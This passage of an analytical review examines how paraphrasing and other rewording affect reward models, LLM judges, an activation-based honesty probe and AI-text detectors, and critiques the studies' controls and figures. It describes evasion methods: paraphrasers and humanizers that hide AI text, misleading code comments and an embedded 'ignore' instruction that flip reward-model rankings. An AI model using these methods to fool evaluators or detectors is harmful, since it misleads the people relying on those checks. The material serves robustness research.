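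About 90% of the texts that the search programs produced failed the human check, which required at least four of five annotators to choose the original label. Some unaltered texts would have failed too, so the correct label had changed for fewer than 90%.

A rewording that fools many detectors isn't necessarily a good paraphrase. In *Elephant in the Room* (2020), TextFooler's rewordings got the best human ratings for quality overall but were the least likely to fool other models. A test should therefore report, for each search method separately, how often the original label still fits the reworded text.

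### Controls

The team should reword sound essays as well as fallacious ones. If it reworded only the fallacious ones, a detector that flagged every reworded text would look perfectly robust. Rewording both also shows how the detector fails. If the scores of both fall by 0.2, the detector can still rank the essays as before and may only need a new threshold. If only the fallacious essays' scores fall, the detector has become worse at telling them from sound ones. Zha and colleagues include rewordings of both human and AI text for a similar reason.

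The test needs more than one paraphraser because each leaves its own traces. If Generator A rewrites the student essays, they become more like the detector's training data, and the detector's verdicts may improve for that reason alone. Zha and colleagues used three language models to paraphrase the human texts. If the detector's flip rate is high with one paraphraser and low with two others, the cause is probably a change specific to the first. That change may be in formatting, since a paraphraser that merges paragraphs would confuse a detector that relies on paragraph count.

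The comparison also has to use the original versions of the same held-out texts. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a method for telling honest from dishonest answers using a model's internal activations. Its AUROC was nearly 1 on the kind of data used to develop it, but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions. Word substitution, restructuring and back-translation all gave nearly the same result. If rewording had caused the drop, these methods would probably have lowered the score by different amounts, so the new questions may have caused much of it. To find out, the method would have to be scored on the same 106 questions in their original wording.

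An LLM judge needs one more control, because it may give different verdicts on the same text. Faghih and colleagues avoided most of this variation by using settings that make a model always choose its most likely output. Where that isn't possible, testers can run the judge twice on each original and count how often the verdict changes. If it changes on 4% of unaltered essays and 6% of reworded ones, the rewording accounts for only about a third of the changes on reworded essays.

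## What does rewording do to reward models and other content evaluators?

Rewording two answers to the same question often changes which of them a reward model scores higher. The most detailed evidence comes from *reWordBench*, in which Wu and colleagues altered the items of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Each of RewardBench's 2,985 items has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing would get about 50% of items right.

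Wu and colleagues tested ten models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Seven score one answer at a time and three choose between two. The researchers altered the test items in 28 ways. Nine of the alterations use fixed templates, such as putting spaces around punctuation. Ten imitate changes that happen in ordinary use, including paraphrases, typing errors and speech-recognition mistakes. The other nine target code, maths or safety items.

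The table shows the accuracy of two models from the developer Skywork before and after some of these changes. The 8B model scores answers and the 70B model chooses between them.

| Change | Skywork 8B | Skywork 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 93% → 92% |
| Typing errors in 30% of words | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-70B | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
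| "# bad" added to every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" added to the better program, "# good" to the worse | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |

The lookalike letters are striking because a person reading the answers wouldn't notice any change. The two rows on code comments are controls for each other. Adding the same comment to both programs did no harm to these models, so they must have been relying on the claims in the comments about the code. An accuracy of 22% is far below chance, so the comments usually influenced the models more than the code itself did.

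### Rankings and scores

Wu and colleagues measure how accurately reward models rank answers, because even a harmless change may justify a lower score for both answers. Ranking accuracy suits a reward model that only has to pick the best of several answers, but it is too lenient a measure for a detector with a fixed threshold. Scores also matter when developers use a reward model to train a chatbot, and Wu and colleagues found that some changes moved the scores a lot while hardly affecting ranking accuracy.

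Their main measure, the drop in accuracy, can also hide changes that cancel out. One model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, rose from 71% to 83% accuracy when they added strings of phrases like "and true is true" to the prompt and both answers. By this measure it did better than a perfectly robust model, whose accuracy would not change, even though the phrases add nothing and changed how it ranked the two answers on at least an eighth of the items.

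Some of the drops may be legitimate. Wu and colleagues checked only small samples by hand to see whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. In one of their examples, converting text to speech and back turned the better answer, "Dolphin and shark", into "Dolphin in Shark", which no longer clearly names two animals. Paraphrasing can also shrink a real difference in quality. If the worse answer was clumsily written, Llama-3-70B may have improved it. People would have to judge the reworded pairs again to show how much of the 10- and 16-point drops in the table comes from these changes in meaning and quality.

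### The maths answers and their format

In RewardBench's maths items, the better answer always gives its result in a LaTeX box, while the worse answer always gives it under the heading "# Answer". A model could therefore get every item right from the formatting alone, without checking any maths.

Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the solutions unchanged. The Skywork 8B model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, the largest drop among the ten models. Changes in the other nine ranged from a 19-point loss to a 1-point gain, so some leading models barely relied on format.

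A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the Skywork model relied on it. Suppose the model decides a share $f$ of the items by format alone and the rest by content, with accuracy $a$. Then

$$\text{original accuracy} = f + (1-f)\,a, \qquad \text{swapped accuracy} = (1-f)\,a$$

The difference between the two accuracies is $f$, or about 23%, and $a$ is about 95%. If both answers had the same format, the model would have to guess on that 23% of items, and its accuracy would be about 85%. So the original test overstates the model's skill, and the swapped test understates it because the format points to the wrong answer. A real model probably weighs format and content together on every item, but the same reasoning applies. Putting both answers in the same format would test mathematical judgement most fairly, while swapping the formats is better for exposing the model's reliance on format.

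Of the seven reward models, the one that was most accurate on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations. A developer who picks a reward model from the RewardBench ranking may therefore not get the one that is most accurate on unfamiliar text.

### Penalising different scores for paraphrases

To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues added a penalty to its training. Each training example has a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a human score $s$. They had Llama-3-70B paraphrase every answer, giving $\tilde{y}$, and trained the reward model $RM$ to minimise the average of

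$$\left(RM(x,y) - s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(RM(x,y) - RM(x,\tilde{y})\right)^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong score, and the second penalises different scores for an answer and its paraphrase. The second term has a weight $\alpha$, usually 10. If people gave an answer a 4 and the model gives it 3.8 but gives the paraphrase 3.0, the first term is 0.04 and the weighted second term is 10 × 0.64 = 6.4. Training will then mostly pull the two scores together. A model could make the second term zero by giving every answer the same score, so a large $\alpha$ can make scores less accurate.

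The table compares a reward model trained the standard way with one trained with the penalty. "Altered" covers all the changes that apply to a category.

| Category | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered items | Drop, all changes | Drop, paraphrase only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 15.3 → 7.9 | 5.0 → 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 16.6 → 8.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 |
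| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 9.2 → 5.8 | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 → 15.8 | 4.9 → 5.5 |

On Chat, the drop across all changes nearly halved, from 15.3 points to 7.9. But only 4.3 points of that 7.4-point reduction came from higher accuracy on the altered items. The other 3.1 came from lower accuracy on the originals. On Safety, the drop shrank even though the model became less accurate on both the original and altered items. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the training data had no items specifically about safety.

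They conclude that learning to handle paraphrases carries over to other kinds of change. The model became 3 to 4 points more accurate on altered items in three of the four categories. A version trained on the same paraphrases as ordinary extra examples improved less, so the penalty itself seems to have helped. One change puts a copy of the better answer before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it. The drop in accuracy from this change shrank steadily as $\alpha$ increased.

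The results for paraphrases don't fit this explanation well. On Chat Hard, where the answers differ more subtly, the paraphrase drop was almost the same for both models, at 6.6 points for the standard model and 6.4 for the one with the penalty. Subtracting these drops from accuracy on the originals gives about 64% on paraphrases for the standard model and 60% for the one with the penalty. On Chat, the figures are 88.6% and 89.1%, so the paraphrase drop shrank there mainly because accuracy on the originals fell. The penalty did little for accuracy on paraphrases even though Llama-3-70B wrote them for both training and testing, which should have made the test easier.

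So robustness to paraphrases can't simply have spread to everything else. Perhaps the penalty made the model rely less on surface features in general, which helped most where the changes were drastic. The drop from paraphrasing grew slightly on Reasoning, from 4.9 to 5.5, but that figure is hard to interpret because the category consists of maths and code, which the paraphrases left out, according to the paper's appendix.

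Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from a chatbot. An LLM judge preferred the more robust model's picks in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was again Llama-3-70B, so it may have favored answers that resembled the paraphrases in the training data. When they compared only answers of nearly equal length, the more robust model's win rates were 58%, 57% and 52% in three settings. Each setting had only 100 to 250 comparisons, too few to distinguish 52% from a tie.

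### A rebuilt test and another remedy

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, rebuilt the benchmark from its description because Wu and colleagues hadn't released it. They report results for 23 changes and used GPT-4o for the paraphrases. Their results confirm the problem, but they didn't test the remedy of training a model with the paraphrase penalty.

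One objection to training a reward model on paraphrases is that a paraphrase may accidentally change something that matters, such as a fact, and training would then teach the model to ignore the difference. Another is that paraphrases vary in fewer ways than the answers the model will score in use.

Their own method, Crome, teaches the model what should change a score as well as what shouldn't. Gemini 2.0 Flash first lists five qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of these respects, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. To discourage shortcuts, they also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

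$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is lowest when $\Delta$ is 0. Since neither answer has anything to do with the question, only features such as length and style could separate them, and the model learns to give those no weight.

The table gives accuracies for models based on Gemma-2-9B that choose between two answers. RRM is an earlier method that also adds answers from other questions.

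| Training | Held-out training source | RewardBench | Rebuilt reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

On held-out items from the training source, the three models score within about a point of one another and Crome scores lowest, so a developer relying on internal validation would have had no reason to choose it. On reworded items, Crome scores almost 13 points higher than the standard model.

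The comparison with RRM is fairer, because both methods used about 3.5 times as much training data as the standard model. Crome's lead over RRM is 8.0 points by these figures, though the paper's text gives 7.0. When Srivastava and colleagues used a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B, instead of Gemini to write the examples, Crome's accuracy on the reworded items was 67.9%, and its lead shrank to 3.2 points. They take this as a sign that the method works without a strong model to write the examples. The remaining lead supports that, but it is less than half the original.

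Training with paraphrases as the tied pairs made the model more robust than training with no tied pairs, but other kinds of pair did better. The best results on reworded items came from rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping the worse answer's style.

All three models still did much worse on the reworded items than on RewardBench. The gap was 21 points for the standard model and 15 for Crome, although the two averages weight the items differently.

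### An honesty probe that failed on paraphrases

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* found a much larger drop. The study fine-tuned one copy of each of five language models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then trained probes to tell the "honest" copy from the "dishonest" one by their internal activations. The probes' AUROC fell from nearly 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions.

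The study concludes that the probes depended heavily on the wording of the questions, but it reports no score for the same questions unparaphrased.

Other results in the study make new questions an unlikely alternative explanation. Keeping all the answers to each question together, in either the training set or the test set, lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02. The probes also scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on exam questions in subjects such as biology and philosophy, even though these questions differ from the training questions far more than a paraphrase does.

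A more likely cause is a difference between the fine-tuned copies. The study notes that the copies used in the paraphrase test may have been trained with different settings from the originals, because the original computing environment was lost. In a control experiment, probes distinguished two copies of a model fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Fine-tuning evidently leaves detectable traces, so a probe that had partly learned the traces in the original copies could fail on new ones, whatever the wording. That would also explain why all three kinds of paraphrase hurt performance about equally. Checking this would require running the original questions through the same copies as the paraphrases.

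### LLM judges and reworded answers

For LLM judges, a small test from the research organisation RAND includes the repeat control that such tests need. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase texts and checked the results with another model and by hand. They then had four judges grade them: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They also gave the judges unaltered texts several times, and texts with extra spaces, blank lines or indentation. These are the average shares of verdicts that matched the expected one:

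| Texts | Unaltered, repeated | Paraphrased | Layout changed (three tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays, marked 1 to 6 | 38% | 60% | 35–53% |
| Answers to harmful requests (HarmBench) | 68% | 72% | 50–62% |
| Answers on security risks (FORTRESS) | 83% | 58% | 73–83% |

The judges scored 60% on the paraphrased essays and even lower on the unaltered ones, so most of their errors on the paraphrased essays must have causes other than paraphrasing. Without the scores on unaltered texts, the 60% would look like a serious failure. Scores clearly dropped after paraphrasing only on the FORTRESS answers, by about 26 points.

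Each paraphrase test had just ten texts, so a few bad paraphrases could have misled all four judges at once. The small samples also weaken Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes do more harm than paraphrases. On average, layout changes did more harm on essays and HarmBench, but paraphrases did more harm on FORTRESS. On essays, the judges were about as accurate with altered layouts as with the original ones.

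The share of exact matches also doesn't show how large the errors were. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error rose from 0.4 marks on the unaltered essays to 1.2 on the paraphrased ones, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.9 to 0.6. Each judge gave the expected mark to between five and seven of the ten paraphrased essays, so Gemini must have missed the rest by at least 2.4 marks on average, on a six-point scale. With so few essays, these differences are weak evidence, but a larger test should report the size of the errors as well as the number.

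Other recent work rewords the judge's instructions instead of the graded text. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge can agree well with people on average but still change its verdict on individual items when the instruction is reworded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested six families of judges on 12 datasets and reduced the problem by combining verdicts from several wordings of the instruction. Doing this throughout took five times as much compute as a single verdict, while doing it selectively took about twice as much and gave 86% of the benefit.

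Combining verdicts in this way doesn't protect against rewording of the graded text, because a judge that gives low marks to short sentences may do so under every version of the instruction. The debating-site team would therefore have to vary the essays and the instruction separately.

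## What does rewording do to AI-text detectors?

For an AI-text detector, the right verdict on a reworded text depends on what counts as AI-written, and researchers disagree about that.

In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested Binoculars, a detector that compares how two related language models predict a text, at a threshold that flagged about 1% of human texts. After a program paraphrased the human texts, Binoculars flagged 14% of them. Its error rate on the paraphrased texts depends on how they are labelled, because it is 14% if they still count as human and 86% if they count as AI-written.

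How paraphrased texts are classified can also change which detector looks better. Fast-DetectGPT, which checks whether a text's wording is more predictable than close alternatives, flagged 20% of the same paraphrased texts. It did worse than Binoculars if those texts count as human, but better if they count as AI-written.

### Who wrote a reworded text?

Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, compare several published definitions of such text. One covers any text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended", which would include a student's essay after ChatGPT had corrected the grammar. Another covers content "generated by LLMs", which doesn't make clear whether the corrected essay counts. Geng and Poibeau argue that most detectors target a narrower category, the text that models write in response to common, direct prompts.

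Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, define authorship by how a text came about. They record whether each token came from a person, a model or a mixture of the two. A whole document then counts as AI-written if

$$\frac{\text{tokens written by the model}}{\text{all tokens}} \ge \tau$$

If a model wrote 240 of an essay's 400 tokens, the AI-written share is 60%. The essay counts as AI-written if the threshold $\tau$ is 0.5 and as human-written if $\tau$ is 0.8. Many studies don't state their threshold.

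Rewording makes it harder to label a text as human or AI-written, because human wording that a model has corrected counts as mixed and doesn't add to the model's share. If a model rewords a person's essay and every token counts as mixed, the model's share is zero and the essay is labelled human, but it may be labelled AI-written if the model's new words count as its own. When a person rewords a model's text, the model's share falls with each word they replace, so the label can change to human even though the model supplied all the ideas.

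Other definitions label each sentence separately, or flag an AI sentence only if the writer's prompt broke a rule. The second would suit a school that allows using AI to correct grammar but not to draft.

Dycke and colleagues compared different definitions of AI-generated text on the same set of texts. They logged every edit and prompt while 99 people wrote more than 350 texts, mostly with a model's help. They report that detectors often do well only under particular definitions, so a published error rate for reworded text applies only to the definition used to label the texts.

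### The 2023 results and the theoretical limit

In 2023, Krishna, Song and colleagues introduced DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter version of the language model T5 that they fine-tuned to paraphrase text. According to Shill and Nandi, its paraphrases made detectors' performance collapse. Krishna and colleagues proposed retrieval as a defence, in which a model's operator stores the model's outputs and compares suspect texts with them.

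Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues paraphrased AI text repeatedly, and argued that the weakness is fundamental. Their argument rests on the total variation distance, $TV$, between human and AI text. This is the largest possible difference between the share of AI texts and the share of human texts that any rule could flag. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. A detector with a false-positive rate of $x$ can therefore catch at most a share $x + TV$ of the AI texts, and never more than all of them. Averaging this limit over all values of $x$ gives a limit on AUROC:

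$$\text{AUROC} \le \int_0^1 \min(x + TV,\, 1)\,dx = \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

No detector can have an AUROC above 0.68 if $TV$ is 0.2, or above 0.995 if $TV$ is 0.9. So the bound rules out good detection only if human and AI text are close, and it doesn't establish how close they are.

Binoculars caught 68% of AI texts that DIPPER had paraphrased while flagging about 1% of human texts. The total variation distance between the paraphrased and human texts must therefore be about 0.67 or more, so the upper limit on any detector's AUROC is roughly 0.95 or higher. Better paraphrasers could reduce the distance.

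Chakraborty and colleagues, whom Geng and Poibeau quote, replied that detection remains possible unless human and AI text are completely indistinguishable, but needs more samples as they become more alike. Suppose a detector flags 40% of human texts and 60% of AI texts, so it is almost useless on a single text. Given 100 reviews from one account, it would flag about 40 if a person wrote them all and about 60 if a model did. If the detector's errors are independent, attributing the reviews to a model when more than 50 are flagged would be right about 98% of the time. This helps a website that checks accounts, but not a teacher with one essay.

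In 2024, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues released RAID, a benchmark with over six million texts by 11 language models. It includes versions of texts that DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, has reworded once. RAID helped make paraphrasing a standard test for detectors.

### Rewording human text as well

Most tests compare reworded AI text with untouched human text. Shill and Nandi also tested reworded human text, using 720 AI texts and 1,440 human texts from RAID. They set each detector's threshold on half of the unaltered human texts to give a false-positive rate of 1%, and measured its errors on the rest. These are the results for six of their nine detectors after a single paraphrase by DIPPER:

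| Detector | AUROC, original → paraphrased AI text | AI texts caught, original → paraphrased | Paraphrased human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 → 0.935 | 74% → 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (with GPT-Neo) | 0.828 → 0.913 | 69% → 59% | 20% |
| Lastde | 0.840 → 0.814 | 41% → 18% | 1% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.752 → 0.693 | 21% → 6% | 0% |
| RADAR | 0.874 → 0.857 | 24% → 21% | 3% |
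| RoBERTa (trained on HC3) | 0.724 → 0.814 | 23% → 19% | 7% |

The first four use a language model's predictions and need no training texts, while the last two are trained classifiers. AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors, but all nine caught fewer AI texts at the fixed threshold.

Both can happen because DIPPER leaves traces of its own. On the original texts, Binoculars ranked every ChatGPT text above every human one, but its AUROC was only 0.430 on texts that MPT, an older model, wrote by choosing words partly at random. Paraphrasing made the scores of AI texts more uniform. Low-scoring AI texts probably rose above many human ones, which raised AUROC, while some high-scoring AI texts fell below the strict threshold.

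When DIPPER had paraphrased the human texts too, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.81, slightly lower than on the originals. None of the nine detectors ranked the texts significantly better than before. Binoculars did get better at telling paraphrased AI text from ordinary human text, so Shill and Nandi go too far when they conclude that the gains under the usual test aren't real. But the gain disappears if human writers use the same paraphraser.

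By contrast, when about a fifth of the words were replaced with synonyms, Binoculars caught only 30% of the AI texts, because machine text consists largely of probable words and the synonyms were less probable. The detectors that need no training texts flagged at most 0.3% of the human texts reworded this way as AI, so rewording human text doesn't always make it look like AI text.

Shill and Nandi say that replacing words with synonyms barely affected the trained classifiers, whose AUROC fell by less than 0.03. At the fixed threshold, however, the share of AI texts that RADAR caught fell from 24% to 16%.

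One attempted defence was to paraphrase each suspect text five times and run Fast-DetectGPT on the results, but its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81. *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* (2024) instead uses a model that tries to restore the wording from before the paraphrase, which raised the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.77 to 0.89 on Reddit texts. These results don't conflict, since paraphrasing again adds new traces, while inversion tries to remove those left by the earlier paraphrase. Inversion also depends on recognising which texts are paraphrases. On another dataset, a weaker way of recognising them lowered the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.92 to 0.86.

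### Is repeated paraphrasing harder to detect?

Zha and colleagues built PADBen to study repeated paraphrasing. It has five types of text: human sentences, AI sentences, human paraphrases of human sentences, AI paraphrases of human sentences, and AI sentences paraphrased by AI once or three times. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the AI sentences by continuing the opening words of the human ones.

They distinguish two kinds of attack. In "authorship obfuscation", someone has a model paraphrase another person's writing. In "plagiarism evasion", someone has a model paraphrase AI text. Here are the AUROCs of three of the 11 detectors when they compared pairs of sentences:

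| Sentences to tell apart | RADAR | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI | 0.910 | 0.787 | 0.457 |
| Human and AI after three paraphrases | 0.909 | 0.606 | 0.457 |
| Human paraphrase and AI paraphrase of human text | 0.728 | 0.638 | 0.399 |
| AI paraphrase of human text and AI paraphrase of AI text | 0.748 | 0.503 | 0.505 |
| AI text after one paraphrase and after three | 0.526 | 0.476 | 0.498 |

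Zha and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that detectors "fail catastrophically" on repeatedly paraphrased text. Paraphrasing three times clearly hurt Fast-DetectGPT but made no difference to RADAR, which its developers had trained against a paraphraser. Binoculars was already no better than guessing on unparaphrased sentences, so paraphrasing could hardly make it worse. Single sentences probably give it too little text to work with.

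The results also don't show that three paraphrases weaken detection more than one, because no test compares human text with AI text paraphrased once. The last row suggests that the extra rounds had little effect. If Fast-DetectGPT can't distinguish text paraphrased once from text paraphrased three times, its scores were probably similar for both, and most of the drop in detection probably came from the first round.

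Zha and colleagues propose an "intermediate laundering region" to explain why repeated paraphrasing works. In this region, a text's meaning has drifted but the model's way of writing remains. As evidence, they report that ten rounds of paraphrasing moved human texts steadily further from their original meaning, while their distance from AI text stayed at about 0.70. But in another of their experiments, AI text and paraphrased human text were only 0.21 apart. The first comparison probably used texts on different topics, and if so, the constant distance is weak evidence about style.

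Predictability may be a simpler explanation for Fast-DetectGPT's drop. Zha and colleagues found that plain AI sentences were the most predictable to GPT-2, while repeatedly paraphrased sentences and human ones were less predictable. They had also increased the randomness of the model's word choice with each round of paraphrasing. The paraphrased sentences would be harder to classify with a detector that looks for predictable wording.

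Detectors do poorly at telling paraphrased human text from paraphrased AI text. Zha and colleagues count this as a failure, but it is one only if human text still counts as human after a model rewords it. If the model's wording makes both texts AI-written, a good detector should flag both, and an AUROC near 0.5 is not a fault.

### Four kinds of paraphrase in eight languages

In *DETECTRL-X*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 detectors on human texts from before 2022 and on texts by four recent models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The benchmark has a two-way task, human or AI, and a three-way task that adds a separate class for human text refined by a model.

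The scores are macro F1, which needs care here. A detector that always gives the same answer has a recall of 1 and a precision of $1/k$ on one of $k$ equally common classes, and an F1 of zero on the rest. Its macro F1 is therefore

$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{2}{k+1}$$

which is 33.3% for two classes and 16.7% for three. Scores near these values mean that the detector has stopped distinguishing the classes.

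| Detector | Two-way, unaltered → paraphrased | Three-way, unaltered → paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa (trained) | 99.96 → 73.43 | 96.81 → 85.25 |
| XLM-RoBERTa (trained) | 99.95 → 77.32 | 94.40 → 77.03 |
| Binoculars | 75.87 → 53.48 | 44.06 → 32.63 |
| GECScore | 83.22 → 38.01 | 56.60 → 31.03 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 54.22 → 42.89 | 32.14 → 26.36 |
| Lastde++ | 38.98 → 53.12 | 16.67 → 16.67 |

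Lastde++ looks perfectly robust in the three-way task because it gave every text the same label both before and after paraphrasing. In the two-way task, its score rose after paraphrasing, but it had started close to the minimum for a useless detector. Its threshold was probably a poor fit even before the texts were paraphrased.

The paper says that rewording hurts statistical detectors, which rely on measures such as predictability, more than trained ones. In the two-way task, paraphrasing lowered the average score of the nine statistical detectors by 25 points and the average of the three trained detectors by 28. But the statistical detectors started much lower, and paraphrasing brought their average down to 43, not far above 33. The trained detectors were still clearly better on paraphrased text.

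Some of the figures for statistical detectors also look wrong. Revise-Detect has a macro F1 of 0.00 on unaltered text at a threshold meant to give 1% false positives. But a detector that correctly labels 99% of human texts must have a macro F1 of about 33% or more when the classes are balanced. Either the threshold set on the training texts didn't work at all on the test texts, or the figure is an error.

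Detector scores also depended on the type of paraphrase. For four representative detectors, average scores ranged from 39% on paraphrases by a version of the language model mT5 to 58% on back-translation. The researchers had fine-tuned mT5 on pairs of AI and human texts, so, unlike an ordinary translation system, it may have learned to replace features of AI writing with human ones.

mDeBERTa scored higher on paraphrased text in the three-way task than in the two-way task, even though three classes are usually harder. One possible reason is that its training data for the three-way task included human text that a model had refined, which may resemble paraphrased text.

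Labels in such benchmarks can be wrong even when the definition is clear. Shill and Nandi found that 336 of the 1,008 texts labeled human were machine text in a prepared test set from DetectRL, the English-only predecessor of this benchmark. A perfect detector would appear to have a 33% false-positive rate on that set.

### Do the best detectors lose the most?

In *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, Shportko and Verbitsky (2025) argue that detectors face a trade-off between performance and resilience. They compared Binoculars, a fine-tuned RoBERTa and a classifier that uses five simple features, such as average word length, and also combined the methods. They then had a commercial rewriting service paraphrase 201 AI texts and mixed the results with 201 human texts.

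| Method | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.750 | 0.553 |
| RoBERTa | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Simple features | 0.721 | 0.668 |
| All three combined | 0.806 | 0.672 |

Paraphrasing lowered the F1 score of Binoculars the most and that of the simple features the least. However, RoBERTa, the simple features and the combination all ended up within 0.01 of 0.667, the F1 of a detector that flags every text in a balanced set. Without their false-positive rates, we can't tell whether they still distinguished AI text from human text or just flagged nearly everything.

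The drops are also hard to interpret because the "before" scores come from the full test set of about 74,000 texts, whose mix of human and AI text may differ from that of the paraphrased set. After paraphrasing, none of the differences between methods was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The combination scored highest both before and after paraphrasing, so these results don't show that a user must choose between accuracy and resilience.

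### Can rewriting make AI text easier to detect?

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, report that rewriting AI texts to sound more human often strengthened the signal of machine authorship. They asked the language model Mistral-7B to do the rewriting, repeated this three times, and ran a RoBERTa detector on the results.

However, their own figures show slightly weaker detection. The detector's average score started at 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1, so it could hardly have risen. It fell to 0.9491, and the share of AI texts the detector missed rose from 0% to 5%.

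Rewording did raise verb diversity, from 0.77 to 0.92, compared with 0.57 for human text. This measure is the number of different verbs divided by the total number of verbs. Creanga and Dinu believe that the detector treats high diversity as a sign of AI. But the rewritten texts had only 18 verbs on average, while the AI texts had 50 and the human texts 62. Shorter texts repeat fewer verbs, so the increase may come mostly from their length.

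Catching 95% of the rewritten texts is also less impressive given that the same detector flagged 76% of human research abstracts. Creanga and Dinu say they found no threshold that worked well. If they mean the same texts, this contradicts the AUROC of 1.000 they report on research papers, because a score that high means some threshold would separate human from AI text almost perfectly.

The study is therefore good evidence that this detector withstood one model's rewriting, but not that rewriting helps detection. Other results suggest that rewriting sometimes helps detectors rank AI text above human text. In the study by Baidya and colleagues, light rewriting by a Qwen model slightly raised the AUROC of most detectors. Shill and Nandi saw larger gains with DIPPER, but their detectors still missed more AI text at a fixed threshold after rewriting.

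Differences between paraphrasers probably explain much of the disagreement. DIPPER and Mistral-7B are general tools that leave traces of their own. Shill and Nandi cite a paraphraser that Ranganath and Ramesh trained to evade detectors. Detectors caught an average of 0.1% of the AI texts it reworded, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The effect of rewording also depends on the detector. The humanizer that Jabarian and Imas tested hid many texts from GPTZero but few from Pangram. The role of subject or genre is less clear, because Creanga and Dinu give only an overall result for Mistral's rewriting of AI texts that ranged from Reddit posts to research abstracts.

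## Does training on more varied text close the gap?

Training on more varied text usually makes a detector better on unfamiliar sources, but seldom as good as it is on familiar ones. Most of the evidence concerns AI-text detectors. For content evaluators, joint training on 16 argument datasets and a penalty for scoring paraphrases differently also helped, but did not close the gap.

### More generators

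The debating-site team could have Generators B and C write some of the training essays. If only Generator A marks its fallacies with "Everyone knows that", the phrase would then identify at most a third of the fallacies, so relying on it would help less during training. Cues that all three generators share, such as an emphatic tone that the prompt encourages, would remain as useful as before.

Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, measured the effect of extra generators on AI-text detectors. They used MAGE, a public collection of human and AI text, and trained each detector on 12,000 texts spread evenly over two to five model families. They then tested it on a family they had left out. The table gives accuracy, where guessing would score 50%:

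| Detector | Unseen OPT, two → five training families | Unseen FLAN-T5, two → five training families |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.8% → 78.1% | 51.2% → 58.1% |
| PECOLA | 70.1% → 81.1% | 56.7% → 61.3% |
| SCRN | 69.2% → 76.1% | 53.6% → 57.8% |
| IT:CLUST | 69.4% → 68.4% | 53.1% → 53.6% |
| Pu and colleagues' own | 73.1% → 83.2% | 54.7% → 64.5% |

Four of the five detectors clearly improved on both families. Pu and colleagues kept the volume of text fixed, so their experiment can't test their conclusion that diversity matters more than volume. Their own detector, trained on six families and up to ten times as much text, reached 89.1% on OPT but only 68.9% on FLAN-T5. Some of the rise on OPT may come from the extra text. All these generators date from 2023 or earlier.

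### Separating the generator's style from the label

Pu and colleagues' detector has two branches. One learns whether a text is human or AI, and the other learns which generator wrote it. Each branch compresses the text $x$ into a representation $z$ that should keep information about its own label $y$ and little else. Training therefore tries to minimise

$$-I(z;y) + \beta\, I(x;z)$$

where $I$ measures how much information two things share and $\beta$ sets the weight of the compression. A later training stage penalises the authorship branch if a separate classifier can identify the generator from its output.

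This detector beat plain BERT every time it was trained on six families and tested on the seventh. The gain ranged from 0.3 to 8 percentage points and averaged 3.8. The paper's headline gain of 24.2 points is over Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no training texts. On the same test, the gain over BERT was 1.7 points.

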